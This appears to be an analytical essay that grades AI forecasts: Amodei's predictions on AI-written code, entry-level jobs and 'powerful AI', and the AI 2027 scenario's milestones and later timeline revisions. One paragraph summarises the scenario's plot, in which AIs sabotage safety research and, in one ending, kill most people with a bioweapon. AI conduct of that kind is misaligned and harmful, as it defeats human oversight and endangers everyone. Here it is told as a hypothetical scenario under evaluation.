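Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a rebuttal titled *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It said that AI wrote at least 90% of merged lines (code added to a shared codebase) on only a minority of Anthropic's teams. Redwood estimated the share across the whole company at about 50%, though probably closer to 90% than to 50% if scripts run only once were also counted. Redwood relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff, so outsiders can't check these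 estimates.

Redwood also turned the forecast into a probability. Amodei had said "three to six months", so Redwood guessed that he meant a 50% chance by the midpoint, four and a half months, and about 65% by the end of six. On that reading, Amodei's Brier penalty is 0.42, worse than for a forecast of 50%. The Redwood researcher had expected a miss, and thought he would have outscored Amodei by a little over one bit, meaning he would have given slightly more than twice as much probability as Amodei did to what happened.

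Anthropic's figures rose over the following year. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reports that in January a spokesperson put the share of code written by AI across the company between 70% and 90%, although the head of Claude Code, its programming tool, had said "pretty much 100%". According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that staff merged in May. A footnote adds that when the company's leaders spoke of 90% or more, they had included scripts and experimental code. Eight months earlier, Redwood had asked for a measured figure like the 80% one, along with its definition.

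In October 2026 Anthropic filed documents with the American stock market regulator to sell shares to the public. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) both put Claude's share of the code at 90%. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September. Investors can sue a company over false statements in such a filing, so this number deserves more trust than a remark made on stage. If it measures roughly the same thing as the figure in the June essay, Claude's share of merged lines passed 90% between May and September 2026. That is 14 to 18 months after the forecast was made, compared with the three to six months it predicted and the nine to fifteen Redwood had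 guessed.

Figures for the rest of the industry are older and much lower. Nolan cites a January 2026 study in *Science* which found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that Americans posted on GitHub, where most programmers store their code. Microsoft's figure of about 30% dates from April 2025.

More recent evidence suggests that AI's share of new code has grown a great deal. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a technology blogger who had saved Amodei's forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it, conceded that AI might now write 90% of new lines. He thought that people were writing about as much code as before, while AI added services and apps that nobody would otherwise have written. He had no data, but Anthropic's essay includes some. GitHub recorded about one billion commits, or saved changes, in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, or about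 14 billion a year. If people still made one billion of those by hand and AI made the rest, AI's share would be about 93%. This is a rough estimate, because commits vary in size, AI made some of the 2025 commits, and ordinary automated tools make commits too.

The same growth in volume makes lines of code a poor measure of useful work. According to 金融界's account, which it generated with AI from the filing, each Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of that code, the other 10% would be more than 4.5 times an engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Engineers are surely not typing four times as much as before, so either Claude's share is closer to 98% or other software generates much of the rest.

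One way to measure AI's share of useful work is by how much output would disappear without it. If AI makes people *s* times as productive, its share is 1 − 1/*s*, so a 90% share would require a tenfold gain. In autumn 2025, Anthropic's employees said Claude made them 20–40% faster, which implies a share of 17–29%. In March 2026, the typical answer among 130 of its research staff was a fourfold gain, which implies 75%, though the company thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

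| Whose code, and what counts | 90% by September 2025? | Essentially all by March 2026? | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, by lines | No, about 20–25% in production | Probably not | Possibly above 90% by mid-2026 |
| Everyone's, by useful work | No | No | No good measure |
| Anthropic's, by merged lines | No, about 50% | No, still a little over 80% in May | Above 90% in September 2026 |
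| Anthropic's, with one-off scripts | Close | Close | 90% or more by June 2026 |
| Anthropic's, by useful work | No, about 17–29% | No, at most about 75% | No later figure |

The twelve-month forecast can't strictly be wrong, because Amodei said only that it "may" happen. The six-month forecast was wrong on all but the most generous reading. He still came closer than Krishna to what happened at Anthropic, and he predicted a change that most people thought absurd. Redwood objected more to his calling the forecast a success than to the miss itself, because a company that wants the public to trust its warnings about AI has to be willing to say when it was wrong.

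### Half of all entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Axios reported, based on an interview with Amodei, that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. This is the reporters' summary, so the exact wording may not be his. Taken literally, "one to five years" means a window that opened in late May 2026 and closes in late May 2030.

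Amodei again said "could", so the forecast can't fail. Even if he had said "will", one part of it could come true without the other. Half of the entry-level jobs could disappear while unemployment stayed well below 10%, because young people who can't find office work may take other jobs or stay in education, and students who aren't looking for work don't count as unemployed. Amodei had also said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the effect on work would depend on policy, so the forecast is partly a warning, and he could credit governments if it didn't come true.

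American unemployment has hardly moved so far, and was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The labour force is about 170 million people, so a rate of 10% would mean roughly ten million more people out of work.

The rise in unemployment that Amodei forecast has not happened yet, but this counts against him only slightly because most of the forecast window remains. Suppose a reader gave the rise a 50% chance, spread evenly over the 48 months from June 2026 to May 2030. Six months have passed without it, so 42/48 of that 50% remains, or about 44%. The reader also gave a 50% chance to no rise by May 2030, so the updated estimate is 44/(44 + 50), or about 47%.

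The unemployment rate is also a bad measure of AI's effect on jobs. It reached 10% in October 2009 because of a financial crisis, and another crisis could push it to the level Amodei predicted even if AI had destroyed no jobs. AI could also destroy millions of jobs without raising the rate, if other employers hired the people who lost them. AI's effect is the difference between actual employment and what employment would have been without AI. Nobody can observe employment without AI, so economists estimate the effect by comparing workers whose tasks AI can largely do with workers whose tasks it can't.

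Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), of Stanford, found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The 19% is a relative gap, not the share of those jobs that AI has removed. If employment among the peers had grown by 10%, for instance, employment in the exposed jobs would have fallen by about 11%. The gap would also overstate the number of people left without work if some who would have become junior programmers took less exposed jobs instead, because that would lower employment in one group and raise it in the other.

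Exposed jobs may also differ from the rest for reasons unrelated to AI. Programming is among the jobs most exposed to AI, but software companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. A fall in junior programming jobs after 2022 would therefore appear in the comparison even without chatbots.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people fell in Canada too, but it also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part of the decline. AI fits the pattern in France better. Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.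 Employers who need fewer people can usually stop recruiting more easily than they can dismiss staff, so beginners are likely to suffer first.

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study published by the company, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that junior posts' share of its technical hiring has fallen. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, and managers were looking more for judgement and less for technical knowledge. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be an early sign of what will happen elsewhere. But a smaller share need not mean fewer jobs. A company that goes from hiring 30 juniors among 100 recruits to 60 among 300 has doubled its junior hiring, even though the junior share has fallen from 30% to 20%. Anthropic also owes its growth to AI, so most of these jobs wouldn't exist without it.

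These studies make it plausible that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, but they don't show a loss near half, even if AI caused the whole Stanford gap. Amodei's forecast could still come true by 2030, and he could make it much easier to judge by splitting it into separate forecasts for unemployment and entry-level jobs. He could use the official monthly rate for unemployment. For entry-level jobs, he could choose a published method such as the Stanford one, fix its definitions of "exposed" and "peers" now, and give the chance that the gap exceeds 50% in May 2030. This would make it clear what he had forecast, though critics would still dispute how much of the gap AI had caused.

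### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic also sent the White House its AI policy recommendations. In a blog post about them, which Redwood Research quotes, the company wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." Redwood knew of no other AI company with an official date.

Anthropic and Amodei had also given other versions of this forecast. The blog post cited Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he wrote only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. In the recommendations themselves, Anthropic said that it "could emerge" as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and also that it "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. At the Council on Foreign Relations that same month, Amodei gave a timeline of two, three or "maybe four years", with "70 or 80 percent confidence".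 If powerful AI arrives in 2028, it will fit the "during this Administration" and Council on Foreign Relations forecasts but not the one in the blog post.

Amodei's definition of powerful AI has changed less than his predicted date for it. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeats the six-part definition from his earlier essay. Here is how each part stood in early December 2026.

1. *The AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.* Mathematics comes closest. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. In biology the evidence is thinner. 金融界 reports that Anthropic's researchers, with Claude's help, worked out the structure of a large protein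 particle grown in bacteria and cut its purification from three days to 90 minutes. That suggests a very good assistant, but not necessarily a laureate. For novels there is no agreed test.
2. *It can use everything a remote worker uses, such as video, a mouse and the internet, with more skill than the most capable people.* AI can operate these tools but doesn't yet have the skill. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025.
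3. *It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks.* AI has reached days. METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours, or about three and a half working days.
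4. *It has no body but can control existing robots and laboratory equipment.* It can do this unreliably. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the best general-purpose model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts with a simulated robot.
5. *Its developer can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.* The lower speed is realistic for some jobs. Anthropic describes Claude finding the cause of crashes in about two hours, when an engineer would have needed two to three days. How many such copies the company could run at once is not public.
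6. *The copies can work separately or together.* They already do. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem about whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in performance in a week, and the agents closed 97%. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

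Powerful AI as Amodei defines it has therefore not arrived, mainly because AI systems don't yet meet the second and third parts of his definition. The definition requires one system to have all six properties, so a system that excels at mathematics but fails more than half of ordinary freelance projects doesn't qualify. The forecast's deadline is still a few months away.

Redwood turned the definition into three tests. The AI should be able to carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people could drive that research. It should be able to do virtually all the remote scientific work at any given company or laboratory, in most relevant fields. And it should be able to do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The AI need not be able to do all this work at the same time, because Redwood allowed for shortages of computing power. Redwood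 would consider the forecast clearly wrong if AI was obviously incapable of these things at the start of July 2027, a generous reading of "early 2027".

The claim about AI research is the easiest to judge, at least for people inside the companies. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports the figure that Benaich cited as evidence of speed, but leading 26% of the work is far from doing virtually all of it. In June the company still saw large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. Later, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best of their human experts on eight research tasks. But Jaffe and Sherburn set those tasks, and Anthropic's staff still make most of the decisions about what to work on.

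To test the forecast before 2027, Redwood worked backwards in autumn 2025 from powerful AI arriving in March 2027 and set out what should happen along the way if progress was reasonably smooth. By June 2026, AI should usually succeed at engineering tasks that take an employee two weeks. By September it should usually succeed at tasks that take many months, and by December it should be able to do research engineering without people. Redwood itself expected much less by December, with AI typically handling tasks that take nearly a day and making engineers about 1.75 times as productive.

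To compare these dates with METR's figures, Redwood suggested halving the time horizon, because real work inside a company is messier than METR's test tasks. Half of 27 hours is 13.5, or not quite two working days. That is longer than Redwood expected but far short of many months. The productivity figures favour Anthropic more, since its staff were already estimating a fourfold gain in March 2026, when even the fast timeline predicted only a 1.8-fold one. But Anthropic acknowledges that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up. METR's figure also covers only public models, and the companies have unreleased ones.

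METR finds that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace it would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around May 2027, and a working month by late summer. AI might therefore manage tasks that take "weeks" roughly when Amodei predicted, but it would still fail half of them, making it less reliable than "a smart employee". Redwood also expects the last remaining skills to be the slowest to automate.

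Redwood put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at 6% and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. If it doesn't arrive by then, that outcome will have had a 94% chance under Redwood's forecast and about 50% under Anthropic's, so a reader who started undecided would favour Redwood by a little less than two to one. If it does arrive, the same reader would favour Anthropic by about eight to one. If Amodei did mean about 50%, which he has never said, a miss would be only moderate evidence against him.

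His later statements are less firm about the date. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further, and presented this as what he had written in *Machines of Loving Grace*. That essay appeared in October 2024, so he was giving the same time frame fifteen months later, which made the predicted date later too. He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". Because the whole forecast covered only about two years, almost any miss could be excused with a margin that large.

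In June Anthropic wrote that AI capable of building its own successor was "not there yet", and dated that stage "20XX?" on a chart. By November it sounded more confident again. Europa Press reports that the company now considers a drastic acceleration of progress through AI "imminent". Even if that acceleration comes on time, it will not fulfil the March 2025 forecast, which was for powerful AI.

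### Forecasters who can help their forecasts come true

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it planned to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange. Investors who expect powerful AI soon will pay more for the shares, so Amodei has a financial reason to forecast it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company lists his reputation among the risks to shareholders, which gives it a further reason not to admit his misses. One would therefore expect him to make such optimistic forecasts about speed whether or not he was right.

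Amodei can also help bring about the events he forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve itself, and puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A forecaster who spends that much probably believes his forecasts, but the money also goes toward making them come true.

Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict, in the way Véliz describes, by leading people to act as though the outcome were already settled. If investors believe powerful AI is two years off, they fund the computers it needs. If employers believe AI will soon do junior office work, they may stop hiring beginners before it can, so the jobs disappear by the predicted date. If managers believe AI should be writing 90% of the code, they can tell programmers to use it for everything. Redwood noted that some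 of Claude's share of the code at Anthropic might come from staff using it as much as possible to learn how to use it.

Amodei accepts part of this argument. When asked in March 2025 what could stop progress, he included a loss of faith in the markets, which could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy" by cutting off capital. In his January essay, he complained that the belief in inevitable doom is also self-fulfilling. He didn't apply the point to his own forecasts, but if progress can stop because people lose faith in the technology and withhold money, their confidence must be able to speed it up.

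A forecast that comes true in this way still passes the fulfilment test, but whether the forecaster deserves credit depends on what the listener wants to know. When a builder says a bridge will open in June, a commuter only needs to know whether the builder keeps his dates, even if he controls the work. Someone who wants to know whether Amodei understands the economy will learn more from forecasts he can do little to fulfil. He has a great deal of control over how Anthropic writes its code, some over when powerful AI arrives, and very little over American unemployment, so a correct forecast of unemployment would be the best evidence of his foresight.

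An insider has less excuse than an outsider for a missed forecast. Amodei could see Anthropic's internal figures and could have pushed its programmers towards the target, yet the company took 14 to 18 months to reach what he expected within six.

The best reply to this suspicion is that insiders know more. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that around 2019 he and his colleagues extrapolated from models that cost a few thousand dollars to train, and expected AI to be earning billions and helping with programming within five years. That forecast came true, though he was recalling it after the event. Todd's comparison also favours the heads of AI companies, whose forecasts overshot only slightly. Anyone who ignored company leaders because of their interests would have been badly surprised by AI's progress over the past few years.

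But an insider's knowledge is mostly about his own company. In 2025 Amodei could see that AI was writing close to 90% of the code on some teams at Anthropic, and he spoke as though the same would soon be true of "the code" in general. His forecast missed by far more outside the company, where he had no such advantage.

Inside information does not seem to fully explain his dates, because his colleagues could see much the same evidence and few are known to have agreed with him. When Redwood examined the forecast in 2025, it knew of only one other person at Anthropic, the co-founder Jack Clark, who expected powerful AI so soon, though many of the others expected it to take only somewhat longer.

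## The AI 2027 scenario and its grades

Amodei gave dates for powerful AI but hardly any milestones on the way to it, so Redwood had to work them out. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, a month after Anthropic's forecast, included its own milestones. It describes the following few years almost month by month, with numbers for computing power, revenue, test scores and the speed of research. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, Eli Lifland tops the all-time rankings of a forecasting site run by the research institute RAND, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They said their goal was "predictive accuracy", and that concrete claims would "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right".

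In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain focuses on building AI that can speed up AI research. Its agents are clumsy in mid-2025. By early 2026 they make software progress 1.5 times as fast, and by early 2027 they can do nearly all of the company's coding. China then steals the model. During 2027 each generation of AI helps to build a better one, until OpenBrain has a superintelligence around the end of the year. Staff notice signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending OpenBrain doesn't slow down, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the other it slows down for a few months and people keep control, though perhaps only a few people hold it.

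### Mode and median

A forecast of when something will happen assigns probabilities to many years. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. If long delays are possible, the median usually falls later than the mode. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 16% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the remaining 47% spread thinly over later years. Their mode is 2027, though they give AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by the end of that year, and their median is in 2029.

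Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when work on the scenario began, but it had moved to 2028 by the time of publication. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that they kept 2027 in the title because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". Kokotajlo's co-authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means there is roughly a one in five chance that events move at least that quickly. A co-author commenting under *my ai predictions for 2027* gave the same figure for himself.

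In *50* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview recorded early that year, Lifland said Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it doesn't arrive by then, a 20% forecast gets a Brier penalty of only 0.04.

The details of the story were even less likely. Lifland put the particular goals that the AIs develop at perhaps 10% or 20%, because any exact guess about them would probably be wrong. He also explained why one can't write a realistic scenario by choosing the most likely event at every step. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any one month, so a story built that way never includes it. But the chance that it happens at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is about 63%. The writers therefore had to include some surprises, though each was improbable, and no scenario could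 satisfy a grader who counts every surprise that fails to happen as an error.

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had backed down from his forecast. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, explained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the papers had compared the old mode (the most likely year), 2027, with the output of a new forecasting model. The model's website had been showing Lifland's settings, which journalists took for Kokotajlo's. *The Washington Post* had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians. In a like-for-like comparison, his median for AGI moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and his mode moved by only one or two years.

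So Kokotajlo did push his forecast back, but by less than the papers reported. The mistake persisted in October 2026, when *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) said his median had moved from 2027 to 2034. Neither year had been his median at the relevant time. By October, Kokotajlo had also moved his forecasts earlier again.

The forecasters are partly to blame for the confusion. They admit that they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently, and Lifland thinks the scenario's name led many readers to fix on 2027. They didn't add a note about modes and medians to the scenario's front page until November 2025. But Alexander had explained the difference when the scenario came out, so they didn't invent it as an excuse after progress turned out slower than the scenario.

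### How the pace multiplier works

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier for the measurable ones. If the scenario predicts that a quantity will reach some level in eight months and it takes ten, the multiplier is 0.8. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 2 means it is twice as fast as predicted.

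The overall figure of about 65% covers very different results. The worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an AI can fix real faults in published software. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached 74.5%. That is 2.5 points of a predicted 13, or about a fifth of the predicted gain. An earlier outside assessment, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, took 65% as the starting score and 75% as the latest one, which makes the gain 10 points out of 20, or half. The two graders agreed almost exactly on where AI had got to, but one found more than twice as much progress because of where he started counting. (Other forecasters were also too optimistic about this test: respondents to a survey expected 88% by the end of 2025, and the best score was 81%.)

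OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion forecast for the leading company. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. Computing power was mostly on schedule, except that no company seemed to have done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was well behind the scenario's prediction, and this matters most because the intelligence explosion of 2027 depends on it. But the forecasters said they had mainly revised their starting point. They now thought AI had helped researchers less in early 2025 than they had assumed, so the level at the end of the year was about what they had originally estimated for its beginning. Readers can't tell from a single multiplier whether growth was slow or the first estimate was too high.

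The overall score also depends on how the results are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. The individual predictions have a mean score of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo rejected these higher figures because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do. Their reason was good, and they deserve credit for following it to a less flattering score.

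They judged the qualitative predictions to be mostly on schedule. As predicted, companies advertised agents as personal assistants, but few people used them. The race between companies was closer than predicted, with a lead of up to two months instead of three to nine. Some predictions were too easy. For example, the scenario predicted that companies would write documents setting out how their models should behave, which they were already doing in April 2025. The prediction that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 was hard to grade. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but users had partly provoked this, and a footnote had excluded anything that users deliberately provoked.

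### From a pace to a date

Lifland and Kokotajlo then used the 65% pace to revise the scenario's dates. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence runs from the start to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, 21 months become about 32 (21 ÷ 0.65), and 33 months become about 51. The takeoff would then run from December 2027 to June 2029, lasting about eighteen months instead of twelve.

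| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |

These calculations assume that the delay grows in proportion to the time elapsed, but it could instead be fixed. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, found that nearly everything predicted for August had happened by the end of September, and called the lag "weeks, not months". If the lag stays at one month, a takeoff predicted for January 2027 begins in February. But the same lag also means that four months of predicted progress took five, a pace of 80%. If that pace continues, the takeoff begins about five months late, in the first half of June.

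Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't fully trust the simple division either. They expected companies to add computing power and staff more slowly in later years, so they moved the estimated takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Later grades

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had raised the estimate of the pace to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They admitted that the scenario's account of China in mid-2026 looked wrong, because China had not merged its AI companies into a national project, though they had been about right on how far Chinese models trailed American ones. They had also expected OpenBrain to be secure against criminal gangs and disloyal staff by then, but thought Anthropic and OpenAI probably were not. Their largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. They suspected they had picked the wrong survey to measure this, since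 AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier.

Then in November METR reported on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its central finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, converts this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI (2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7), which is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that during 2027 an AI company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all cognitive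 tasks before 2028.

In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model, with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast gets a Brier penalty of at least 0.92. The scenario published in April 2025 turned out closer to the truth than the much more careful August model.

On another measure, AI progress is now behind the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that on a typical path at the scenario's speed, by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on coding tasks that take people about three working weeks, or 120 hours. METR's estimate for the best public models is far lower, at 27 hours, even though it requires only a 50% success rate. METR has changed its tasks since the prediction, and companies have better models that they haven't released, but only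 a very large correction would close the gap.

### Why graders disagree

An independent online tracker follows 53 predictions from the scenario. In 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. If the first three groups count as successes, the success rate is 27 out of 53, or 51%. Excluding the nine that are not yet testable raises it to 61%, and also excluding the emerging ones raises it to 87%. If only confirmed predictions count as successes, the rate is 32% of the 44 testable ones.

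The tracker counts predictions, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo measured speed. A prediction that comes true three months late can still add a full point to the tracker's count, but it lowers the measured pace. The tracker also includes many events that have no natural speed, such as closer ties between AI companies and the Pentagon. Its maintainer noticed that the capability predictions were mostly late, while those about security and government were often early. For instance, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before the scenario's AI reached a similar level. A grader who looks mainly at test scores will therefore judge the scenario more harshly than one who looks at security.

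The widest disagreement came in November 2026. Eleven days after Lifland and colleagues reported that events were ahead of the scenario, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argued that the scenario had wildly overestimated AI. Naam compared the task lengths implied by the scenario with OpenAI's and Google's figures for the real research work their AIs do, at an 80% success rate. The scenario's task lengths were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

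Because task lengths grow by doubling, a factor of 111 is only about 6.8 doublings, which would take about two years at METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implies, so the gap was widening. Since METR's tasks are tidier than work inside a company, both graders may be right about what they measured. They disagree about whether an AI that speeds up research can still be poor at long, untidy jobs, and nobody has yet shown how much such jobs will hold it back.

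Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts most of METR's findings but denies that they support the rest of the scenario. The findings concern the automation of AI research, whereas sceptics mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that outperforms experts at everything. That step may need data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect.

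His objection also applies to the earlier grades. The scenario predicts fairly ordinary progress for 2025 and 2026, and almost all of its unusual claims are about 2027 and later. Someone who expected AI to improve steadily for decades, without an intelligence explosion, could have made many of the same early predictions. The success of those predictions shows that Kokotajlo and colleagues understand the present trend, but it is weak evidence for what they expect to follow.

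### Whether 75% of the pace is a pass

Some earlier predictions can be graded on the same scale. Simon and Newell expected a computer to beat the chess champion within ten years, and it took forty, which is 25% of the predicted pace. Amodei gave Anthropic at most six months to have AI write 90% of its code, and it took 14 to 18 months, or 33% to 43% of the predicted pace. The scenario's 75% is very good by comparison, but the earlier figures are for events that eventually happened, and the scenario's main event has not happened yet.

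Whether 75% is good enough depends on how a listener used the forecast. It was useful to someone who wanted to know in 2025 whether AI would soon transform software work, but someone who planned around superintelligence at the end of 2027 would be a year early at that pace. Under the fulfilment test, the prediction in the title can't be judged until January 2028, when superintelligence will either exist or not. Until then, the pace only measures the forecast's progress.

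Lifland and Kokotajlo describe their method as checking whether events are "roughly on track" or "veering off in a different direction entirely", and then adjusting the dates, but they never say what would count as veering off. They moved the takeoff back when the pace of progress was 65% of the scenario's, and they could do the same at 30%. They could fix this by naming a threshold in advance, for example that a pace below 50% at the end of 2027 would mean the scenario was wrong and not merely early. Events that either happen or don't, such as China merging its AI projects, have no pace, so they need a separate list.

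### How the terms moved

Several of the original terms for grading the scenario have changed. The first problem was that the forecasters published a graph of how METR's time horizon would grow at the scenario's speed, but drew the curve incorrectly. Progress by February 2026 was 0.66 times the predicted pace when measured against the published curve, and 1.04 times when measured against a typical run of the model that was supposed to produce it. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both numbers, but it is more reasonable to treat the published curve as the pre-registered forecast, because it is the one readers saw.

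The August grading also left out old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where the scenario had done worst. This is defensible, because a year-old score is weak evidence of how fast AI is moving now. But part of the rise from 65% to 70–90% may therefore come from the change in measures rather than from faster progress.

The milestones changed too. In 2025 the group forecast a "superhuman coder". Later it used an easier milestone, the "automated coder", which is an AI that a leading company would keep in preference to its human programmers if it had to give up one or the other. By November 2026 the headline forecast was about a superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo's median dates for these milestones moved later, then earlier:

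| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | AGI | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
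| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave four reasons for changing their forecast dates in April. New models had done well, METR had replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon test with version 1.1, and the forecasters now thought that time horizons were doubling faster. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Any comparison of the January and April dates needs to account for this lower requirement.

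A new version of a test can change a forecast even if AI stays the same. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, August 2026) compared the time horizons of seven AI systems that METR had measured with both the old and new versions of its test. On logarithmic scales, the line relating the new time horizons to the old ones had a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). The slope would have been 1 if the new test had changed every time horizon by the same proportion. So when one system's time horizon was twice another's on the old test, it was typically 2.3 times as long on the new one (2 to the power 1.206).

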